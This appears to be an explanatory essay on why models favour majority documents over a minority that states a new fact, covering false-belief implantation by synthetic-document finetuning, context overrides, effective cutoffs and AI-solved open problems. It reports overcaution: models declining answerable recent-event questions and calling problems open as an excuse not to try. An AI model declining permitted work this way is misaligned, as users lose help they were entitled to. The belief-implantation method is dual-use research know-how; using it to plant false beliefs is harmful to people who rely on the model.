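A document that states a fact needs to change the model's predictions less if the rest of the corpus already suggests that fact. For example, other documents might report the Oslin virus in the blood of people with Varn fever without naming it as the cause. A model trained on these might give "the Oslin virus" a probability of 0.3 and "unknown" 0.6. If training once on the document that states the fact added 1 nat to the virus's score, the virus would go from half as probable as "unknown" to about 1.4 times as probable, and greedy decoding would output it.

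The advantage might not last. In the earlier illustration, only 0.31 nats of it remained after 1,000 further updates. That would be enough only if the virus started out at least 73 per cent as probable as "unknown".

Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gives to a false fact before training is a good guide to how well training will implant that fact. They estimated this probability with multiple-choice questions. It accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most of their measures of implantation. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility, on a scale from one to ten, were a much weaker guide.

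However, a fact can follow logically from a corpus without being easy for a model to predict. Yang and colleagues point out that a model trained on some texts that link A with B and others that link B with C may learn both links without learning how A relates to C. If one document connects Varn fever with a certain tick, and another reports the Oslin virus in that tick, the model may not connect the fever with the virus. The document that names the cause would then add nearly as much to what the model learns as it would without the other two.

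### Many documents late in training

After pretraining, developers can also train the model on many documents that state a fact. Little training follows, so the model has little chance to forget the fact, and the new text need not include any documents that contradict it. The new updates can reverse the older documents' effect on the weights.

Slocum and colleagues used this method to teach models false facts, so that they could not have learned them elsewhere. In most of the experiments, they trained the assistant model Llama 3.3 70B on one false fact at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

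For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with supporting evidence and consequences. A language model then produced 40,000 documents that agreed with the description, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. At about 500 tokens each, the documents for a single fact totaled about 20 million tokens. The researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained a model to predict the text, adjusting a small set of added weights.

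They counted a model as believing a fact if its behaviour was consistent with the fact in many situations. They gave it tasks in which the fact mattered indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked it about the fact's consequences, such as safety rules in a commercial bakery, and asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget. Other tests challenged the belief. In one, they told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the fact over four turns of conversation.

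The trained model usually passed these tests, except on the least plausible facts. It used the false baking temperature in its tasks and defended it in the debate. When the researchers repeated the training with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering, more reasoning did not consistently weaken the belief. That model's reasoning started on one side of the question and ended on the other in at most 10 per cent of cases.

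Beliefs usually began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. For plausible facts, repeating fewer documents worked about as well as using more, if the total amount of training stayed the same. For a very implausible fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 reduced belief from 80 to 50 per cent on open questions.

A model trained on paraphrases of the original description answered direct questions about as well as one trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to apply the fact in other contexts. Documents also worked better when they stated the fact clearly and agreed with one another, but making them look more realistic had little effect.

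Training was less effective at instilling the least plausible claims, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. A model trained on that claim used it to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text. Such a law contradicts much of what a model has learned, from formulas to the orbits of planets. By contrast, a false claim about a golfer's decision in 2022 conflicts with only a few documents and almost nothing else that the model can predict.

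The difference also appeared inside the network. Slocum and colleagues trained classifiers to separate false facts from true ones using the internal state of a smaller Llama model. The classifiers detected most of the false facts, but missed all those about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the classifiers could have relied on other traces of the synthetic documents.

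The claim that a virus causes Varn fever, an obscure disease, is more like the claim about the golfer than the one about gravity, because it contradicts ninety-nine documents but no general principle. A few thousand documents stating it late in training would probably be enough to make the model name the virus.

#### What disclaimers changed

Slocum and colleagues also added warnings to the documents. One version began with a line stating that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. Another also listed the false claims. Both warnings reduced belief in the least plausible facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others. When asked, the models easily recognised that such documents were untrustworthy.

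A network shares its weights between contexts, so training on text that stated the false fact after a warning also changed the network's answers to questions without a warning. A predictor that kept every context separate would have learned to state the false fact only after a warning.

Another kind of instruction did prevent the model from believing the false facts. The researchers trained it on conversations that began by saying the facts were false and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer stated the facts. They suggest that the training had mainly changed how the model plays a role. The same instruction was less effective at the top of ordinary documents, though it did prevent belief in the least plausible facts.

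#### A side effect of training on one subject

Training on thousands of documents about one fact can make a model mention it where it doesn't belong. A model that Slocum and colleagues trained on documents about a drug for the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of the training subject in models' internal activity even when the models were processing unrelated web text. Mixing unrelated documents into the training data removed most of this bias, but sometimes made the models learn the intended subject less well. Similarly, a model trained heavily on the Oslin virus might name it when asked about other fevers.

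### One document rewritten as many

A developer with only one document that states the fact can use a language model to write many more from it. Yang and colleagues call this synthetic continued pretraining. Their method, EntiGraph, first lists the people, places and concepts in a text, then prompts a model to describe how the items in each pair and each group of three are related in that text.

GPT-4 produced 455 million tokens of new text from the 265 articles and books, about 350 times the 1.3 million tokens they contained. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the new text and asked it the same multiple-choice questions as before, with and without a search system that supplied passages from the original texts.

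| Further training | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.49% | 60.35% |
| 455 million tokens of rewritten text | 56.22% | 62.60% |

Rewriting therefore gave about 80 per cent of the improvement that search gave. When the researchers trained on smaller samples of the rewritten text, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. As in the experiments on repetition, rewording alone helped less than more varied text. The researchers stopped producing simple paraphrases at 38 million tokens.

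The new text contains no new facts about the articles, so Yang and colleagues built a mathematical model to explain why it helps. They treat knowledge as a set of links between pairs of things and assume that a model learns only the links that its training text states. Each new passage takes two things at random and, if a chain of known links connects them, writes out the chain and the direct link. The share of links learned after t passages is then approximately

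Acc(t) ≈ p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the original text states, and C is the further share that rewriting can supply. The sum runs over groups of links, where μ(k) is the size of group k and aₖ is the chance that the next passage supplies a given link in that group. The model learns links that lie on many chains much sooner than the others. Accuracy therefore rises first in proportion to the amount of text and then with its logarithm. It finally levels off because rewriting can't supply a link that doesn't follow from the original.

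Later experiments give different results for when the levelling off begins. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) compared several methods on the same collection of articles, with up to 700 million tokens of rewritten text. All of them reached a plateau, even when a stronger model wrote the text. Models learned more per token from synthetic questions and answers than from synthetic documents.

That comparison included Active Reading, a method in which a model devises its own ways of studying each text. Yet *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* reports that accuracy kept improving with this method up to four billion words, while it levelled off with paraphrases and synthetic questions. The two studies used different source texts, which may explain the different results.

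If a 1,000-token report on the Oslin virus were expanded at the rate Yang and colleagues used, it would become 350,000 tokens, or 700 documents of 500 tokens each. Alongside ninety-nine documents that say the fact is unknown, these would make up 88 per cent of the total. The model might still not learn the fact, because beliefs began to appear only at 2,000 documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments.

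The result also depends on which documents the developer rewrites. If the developer expanded all hundred documents by the same factor, fact documents would still make up one per cent of the total. The model would learn the name of the virus better, but "unknown" would remain the most probable answer. Rewriting helps the fact prevail only if a person or program has already judged that the document stating it deserves more weight.

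### The document in the context window

A user who pastes the fact document into the conversation before the question avoids both the competition and the forgetting. Attention heads can then bring the name "Oslin" from the document to the position where the model predicts the answer. This requires no change to the weights, so it does not matter how little one update would have changed them or how much of that change later updates would have erased.

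The model needs a general ability to find an earlier statement on a subject and reuse it. It gets a lot of practice at this in pretraining, because names and facts that appear early in a document often recur later. To recall an arbitrary name after a single training exposure, however, the model must have stored that name in its weights.

The context also changes what the ideal predictor would answer. When a passage in the corpus names the cause of a disease and a question about the cause follows, the answer is usually the cause that the passage named. The ninety-nine documents that say the cause of Varn fever is unknown contain no such passage about it, so they have little bearing on what comes next.

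#### How often models follow the text

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested five assistants on 450 trivia questions, mostly about films and books. One sentence before each question gave a wrong answer, such as the name of the wrong director. In a second test, the model first answered the question on its own and then read that a new source disagreed. In a third, on 100 of the questions, the prompt included an instruction to use the model's own knowledge and a warning that the text might contain errors.

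The table shows the share of questions on which each model adopted the wrong answer from the text. A subject counts as obscure or well known based on its Wikipedia page views.

| Model | Sentence before the question | After its own answer, obscure subjects | After its own answer, well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
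| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

A single sentence in the context was therefore usually enough to override the model's stored knowledge. The models relied on that knowledge more often when they had already stated it and the subject was well known. Four of the five did so most often when prompted to. Many of the answers they gave up were wrong to begin with, since the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly without the added sentence.

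Results for open models are more mixed. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 of them with prompts that stated, for example, that London is the capital of Poland and then asked for Poland's capital. Larger models gave the stored answer more often. Most models also did so more often for countries that texts mention frequently, although this effect disappeared in two of the larger Qwen3 models. Replacing the bare statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens made every model more likely to give the prompt's answer, by a median of 19 percentage points.

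The wording of the question had the largest effect. Rewording it changed how often one model gave its stored answer by 95 percentage points. Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that a model has no fixed tendency to favour either the text or its stored knowledge.

#### Following a text without accepting it

A model can repeat a statement from its context without treating it as something it knows. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* placed false facts in the instructions of Qwen3-8B. When the model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the instructions as its source. On simple questions, it stated the false fact as its own knowledge in only 9 per cent of responses. The researchers translated the model's internal activity into words and found that words such as "false" and "wrong" were more prominent when the instructions contained a false fact.

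They then trained the model on documents about many other false facts, stating each document's fact in the instructions before it. When given a new fact in the prompt, the model now stated it as its own knowledge in 65 per cent of responses after training on 100 facts, and in 86 per cent after 10,000. The same work's rates of 28 per cent with 100 documents per fact and 32 per cent with 500 also measure belief in new facts placed in the prompt, so they do not show how many documents it takes to store a fact in the weights.

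For a user who wants to know what causes Varn fever, an answer that cites the pasted report is at least as useful as one that doesn't. Whether the model got the fact from the prompt or from training matters more if someone challenges the answer. Slocum and colleagues found that models often abandoned facts supplied in a prompt when a second model argued against them, but usually kept facts they had learned from thousands of training documents.

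#### When a search tool chooses the text

A search tool can put the fact document in the context window even if the user does not know it exists, but the tool has to find it. If the tool picked ten of the hundred documents at random, it would include the fact document one time in ten. Real search tools do better than that but may still rank an outdated list of open problems first.

The tool may also return both kinds of document. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier studies in which models given conflicting passages preferred the one that agreed with their stored knowledge. For Varn fever, that would be a document that says the fact is unknown. But a model with all the passages in its context can compare their dates and evidence.

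### Varn fever under each condition

The table applies each condition separately to the original example. Its answers are predictions, because the experiments above did not use documents stating that an answer is unknown.

| Condition | Change to the example | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt singles out the document | The user quotes the title of the report | "Unknown" or a guess, unless the model has memorised the report |
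| No competing documents | The ninety-nine ignorance documents are absent | "I don't know" after one reading, the virus after enough of them |
| Reliable source | The report comes from a journal that usually agrees with the rest of the corpus | "Unknown", with a slightly higher probability for the virus |
| Almost predictable fact | Other documents already connect the virus with the fever | The virus, if it was already nearly as probable as "unknown" |
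| Late and in quantity | Several thousand fact documents come at the end of training | The virus |
| One document rewritten as many | Developers train the model on 700 documents based on the report | Possibly the virus |
| Context window | The user pastes the report and asks about it | The virus |

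## Outdated facts and solved problems still called open

In real corpora, a fact often appears in only a minority of documents because it is new. When a company is sold or a mathematician proves a conjecture, a few documents report it, but hardly anyone corrects the older pages.

### A model's effective cutoff

Developers usually publish a model's cutoff date, the date they stopped collecting its training data. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found that a model's knowledge of a subject can date from years earlier. They define the *effective cutoff* for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model matches most closely.

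To find this date, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. A model trained mostly on the 2019 text of a page predicts that text well and does worse on sentences that editors changed later. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

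| Model | Newest training data | Effective cutoff for Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | 2023 | About January 2020 |
| OLMo | 2023 | Early 2020 |
| RedPajama | 2023 | Mid-2019 |

RedPajama's corpus included a complete copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model trained on it best fit text almost four years older. Cheng and colleagues searched the corpus for near copies of the Wikipedia pages they were testing and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80 per cent of the copies came from before 2023, and the model's perplexity was lowest around the versions with the most copies.

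One of the two causes they found is that new web crawls contain old pages. Developers take much of their data from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a 2023 release contains Wikipedia text dating back to 2016. The developers of FalconRW excluded Wikipedia's own site, but their corpus still contained copies of its articles from other sites.

The other cause is imperfect deduplication. Programs that remove duplicates often fail to match two versions of a page that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, so many copies of the older versions stay in the corpus, while the official copy of the current version usually appears once.

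Pythia provides nearly a controlled test. Its corpus deliberately included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. A second set of Pythia models, trained on a deduplicated version of the corpus, had an earlier effective cutoff. With fewer copies of the newest text, the models matched older text, as frequency matching predicts, although deduplication also removed other repeated text. Larger models had the same effective cutoff as smaller ones in both the Pythia and LLaMA families, the latter of which goes up to 65 billion parameters.

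These results are good evidence for the frequency account. They come from base models and measure only how well the models predict text, so neither post-training nor a cautious style of answering could have produced them. But they concern whole pages, and most sentences on a page stay the same from month to month. A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still have learned a particular fact from 2022 if enough documents reported it.

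Checking the causes requires access to the training corpus. Marone told the Allen Institute for AI, in its *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), that the team had also tried the method on closed models but could not verify those findings.

### The current year in a model's predictions

A model can match text from different dates on different subjects. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) estimated the year that a model's grammar implies in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* They gave base models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of past-tense verbs ("was", "were") with that of present and future forms ("is", "are", "will"). The model's *associative current year* is the first year for which the past tense is less probable than the present and future forms.

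Across 13 base models, that year was on average 0.85 years from the end of the training data, compared with 2.71 years for the estimate from Cheng and colleagues' perplexity method.

| Model | End of training data | Best-matching Wikipedia text | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 |

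Verb tense is the better guide to when a developer stopped collecting data. The difference also makes sense if models follow frequencies. Text from 2015 rarely contains the words "In 2022 there", so few old documents compete with the newer ones that describe 2022 in the past tense. But an old encyclopedia page about a city competes directly with the current version.

Counts from OLMo 2's training data support this explanation. In a sample from the first stage of pretraining, the verbs following "In [year] there" switched from mostly past tense to mostly present and future tense at 2020. In the second, smaller stage, they switched at 2024. The 7B model's associative year moved from 2022 to 2024 between the two stages.

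The models learned separately to state the current year. When van Adrichem and colleagues prompted the base versions of OLMo 2 for the current year, the answers varied widely and had a probability of only about 5 per cent. After training on example answers, the models always output 2023, the most common year in those examples.

Telling an assistant the date also has a limited effect. In one experiment, instructions that specified a different year changed the year the assistant stated in 94.6 per cent of cases, but changed the year implied by its verb tenses in only 1.7 per cent. An assistant can therefore give today's date correctly while its other predictions still reflect an earlier date. The experiment did not test whether the date in the prompt changes which facts an assistant recalls.

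### Declining to answer about recent events

An assistant that fails to report a recent event may have forgotten it, or post-training may have taught it to decline such questions. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) recorded both wrong answers and refusals. They used a language model to extract about 8,400 candidate questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then checked these by hand and kept 1,713, including one about the date of an actor's death. They told the tested models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. The model that had extracted the questions scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. The researchers then used a statistical method to look for dates at which a model's average score changed abruptly.

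The table shows the results for two models. The last column gives an estimate of each model's average score on the questions it answered, assuming that every refusal scored zero.

| Model | Date of events | Average score | Refusals | Score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% | 1.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% | 1.75 |
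| Claude Sonnet 4 | After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Up to September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% | 0.28 |

On this estimate, all of Claude Sonnet 4's first drop comes from refusals, because the answers it did give were as good for 2024 as for 2022. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mostly kept answering and got the answers wrong. The scores fit two explanations for Claude's refusals. They could reflect weaker knowledge, since a model that abstains when it is unsure should abstain more often about events that few documents cover, or they could reflect a learned caution about anything recent.

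In Pęzik and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4's first drop comes in the second half of February 2023, when Gemma 3 27B, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also show a drop. They suggest that Claude's drop may mark the end of an initial round of pretraining, followed by training on a limited amount of newer text. But it would be a coincidence if four developers had all stopped collecting most of their data in the same fortnight, so a common cause is more likely, perhaps in the web text available to developers or in the questions.

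An assistant's stated training cutoff is a poor guide to both the date its developer declares and the date the test detects. Grok-4's stated cutoff was November 2023, a year before both of those dates. GPT-OSS-120B's was September 2021, although its developer declared July 2024 and the test detected September 2023. If post-training teaches an assistant to decline questions about events after its cutoff, an assistant that misstates its cutoff may decline questions it could answer from its weights.

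For most of these events, no older document gives a conflicting answer. Nobody wrote about the actor's death before it happened, for example. The test therefore mainly shows what happens when few documents cover a fact, and does not show what happens when many documents contradict the one that states it.

### Answers that used to be right

Old documents conflict more directly with new ones on facts such as who coaches a football team, because they name a different person. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) compiled 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, with the dates on which each answer changed. They tested six assistants with knowledge cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024.

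Two of their examples come from Llama 2 7B, whose cutoff they set at September 2022. Asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, the model named Tom Wolf, who held the office at the cutoff. No training document could have reported his successor taking office, so the balance of documents did not cause this error. Asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, the model named Thomas Tuchel, who had left before the cutoff. The training data could not have included the right answer here either, but it could have included news of Tuchel's departure, and the model still named him.

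A third example is closer to Varn fever because the correct answer was available before the cutoff. When asked who owned the laptop maker Dynabook in 2020, the same model named Toshiba instead of Sharp. Toshiba had sold laptops for decades, so text that connects it with Dynabook probably outnumbers text about the sale, but this is a guess because Elbadry and colleagues did not count documents. Davidson and colleagues also found that models went on accepting an old answer after learning a new one.

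A model can give an outdated answer with high confidence. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether measures of uncertainty or correctness could identify facts that had changed since a model's cutoff. They scored each method by how often it ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. Existing methods scored between 0.49 and 0.56. The frequency account would explain this, because if nearly every document in the corpus names the same coach, the model should assign that name a high probability whether or not the club has since replaced him.

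A simple classifier trained on the models' internal states did much better, with scores between 0.80 and 0.93. The changes happened after the training data ended, so the classifier presumably relied on clues about which facts tend to change, such as the kind of post or how long someone had already held it. In a simulation where a system could check only 20 per cent of its answers, the classifier found 63 per cent of the outdated facts, compared with 49 per cent for a method based on how often each kind of fact changes. Such a classifier could help an assistant decide when to search the web.

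### What "open" meant for the Erdős problems

Mathematicians call a problem open if nobody has solved it. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, many of them obscure, and Thomas Bloom lists them on a website with the status of each. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom began the list in 2023 for his own use, because he found it hard to keep track of which ones had been solved.

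On the site, "open" means only that the owner, Bloom, does not know of a solution. According to a disclaimer, the label reflects his current belief, and papers he does not know of may solve the problem. A page with this label still reads like a statement that nobody knows the answer.

In October 2025, the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed that problem 339 looked too easy to be unsolved. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how he asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to eleven others.

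OpenAI executive Kevin Weil announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reports that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about. Weil later deleted the post.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that the researchers went through every problem listed as open. They gave GPT-5 a link to each problem or a picture of it and prompted it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label.

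Recall would probably have worked less well. Solutions to minor problems get few citations, so a model may have been trained on each one only once or twice. Some of the papers do not mention Erdős. Google's Gemini found that a passing remark in a 1981 paper answered problem 1089, although the paper's author did not realise this. A model could memorise such a remark and still output that the problem is open, because the paper never connects the remark with the problem.

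Searching avoids much of this difficulty, because the model can read a paper in its context window instead of relying on what its weights predict. It can then check whether a theorem in the paper settles the problem as stated. It can also find papers from a rough description of what they should prove, whereas a mathematician often has to guess the right search phrase. Problem numbers don't help find papers older than Bloom's site, which introduced the numbering.

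The researchers did not report what GPT-5 answered without searching, so the episode does not test recall. GPT-5 might have recalled some of the solutions. If it called the other problems open, that could have been because they were labeled open, because it was never trained on the papers that solved them, or because it did not retain what was in those papers. The episode does show that a document in the minority can be right and that a search can find it.

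Labels on the site have since changed quickly. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, a website that tracks the database, counts 224 more resolved problems than in its first snapshot, which raises the resolved share from 35.5 to 47.2 per cent. Web crawls made before a label changed still list the problem as open, so a corpus built from several crawls may include many copies of the old label and few of the new one.

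### A prompt that ruled out the answer "open"

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. The conjecture concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines called edges. It states that if no single edge is the only link between two parts of a graph, then some set of loops together uses every edge exactly twice.

OpenAI published the full prompt in *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. It told the model to assume that a complete proof existed and not to search the web merely to find out whether the conjecture was open, and added, "do not answer that it is open". It also described how to organise up to 64 copies of the model working in parallel and how to check candidate proofs, and told the model to spend at least eight hours before giving up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6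 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, the model needed just under an hour.

The instruction suggests that the people who wrote the prompt expected the model to reply that the problem was open. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports that many mathematicians have had similar experiences, with models citing people's failed attempts as a reason not to look for a new proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told the magazine that most of the prompt is meant to make the model put in the necessary effort.

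This differs from the Varn fever example because no training document contained the answer. The model had to work out the proof, and a learned habit of calling the conjecture open could have stopped it from trying. Fifty years of papers describe the conjecture as unproved, so a text predictor would likely learn that habit. Sutherland describes a similar effect in people, who may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard.

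OpenAI did not publish a comparison using the same prompt without the instruction that ruled out "open" as an answer, so the 64 parallel copies, the checking or the demand for persistence may have mattered more than that instruction. A model might also decline because its post-training rewarded short answers or discouraged claiming a proof without support, and then cite the failed attempts as a plausible excuse. The mathematicians' reports are anecdotes and do not distinguish between these causes.

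### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis gives a clear example of how what is known can change suddenly. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be made true by choosing "true" or "false" for each of its variables. Trying every combination for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed number c greater than zero.

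In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the hypothesis is false. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of the new algorithm. Apart from smaller factors, it is

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

The exponent grows more slowly than n, so for any c, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(cn) steps. The refutation has a computer-checked proof. Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a computer-checked proof, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

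The older text covers 27 years. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that researchers were unlikely to disprove assumptions of this sort in the near future. He named a stronger version of the hypothesis, which the new algorithm also refutes, and the Unique Games Conjecture. His *Open No More* (2026) describes a release on 6 October 2026 in which OpenAI's models solved 372 open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. The release contained 722 manuscripts, so on the day it appeared, a typical problem on the list had about two documents that solved it and perhaps decades of text that called it open.

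If a future corpus had fifty documents that treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as open for every one that reports its refutation, a model that matched those frequencies would call the hypothesis false about 2 per cent of the time. The true ratio is unknown, and it would change as researchers wrote more about the refutation.

Many of the older documents use the hypothesis to derive other results without discussing whether it is true. For example, they show that if it holds, finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a graph takes exponential time. A model trained on them could repeat such a result as the best evidence that the task is hard, even if it has learned that the hypothesis is false. As Fortnow points out, the refutation does not make those conclusions false. It only removes this argument for them, which is a harder change to learn than a new answer to one question.

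A document's date may not show how old the beliefs it describes are. On 1 November 2026, Fortnow's co-author Bill Gasarch published *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* He had written most of it two years earlier to describe what researchers believed then. He explains this at the top, but a program that split the post into passages could drop the explanation and keep the new date.

New text also goes out of date quickly. In *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), Gasarch updates a five-week-old post about ω, a number that measures how fast the work of multiplying two n-by-n matrices grows with n. In August 2026, Google DeepMind showed that ω is below 2.37117. In October, OpenAI lowered the upper bound to 2.25, and in November it proved that this could not be improved. A corpus collected at the end of 2026 would include a few weeks of text with the final answer and many years of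 text with larger values.

A model whose training data end before October 2026 will call the Exponential Time Hypothesis open because its training data describe it only that way. Testing whether the older text outweighs the new requires models trained on later data. If one of those models still calls the hypothesis open, the cause may be post-training, for instance if the model states too early a cutoff or has learned to be careful about recent claims. The new documents could also lead it to hedge, since Fortnow considered the hypothesis dead but wrote that he had not checked the proof himself.

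A developer could tell some of these explanations apart by testing the base model. If the base model predicts that the hypothesis is false and the assistant outputs that it is open, post-training caused the difference. If both produce "open", the developer could give the base model the start of a survey article dated November 2026. If "false" then becomes the most probable continuation for this hypothesis but not for similar ones that are still open, the model has learned about the refutation, and the older documents outweigh it when the question has no date.
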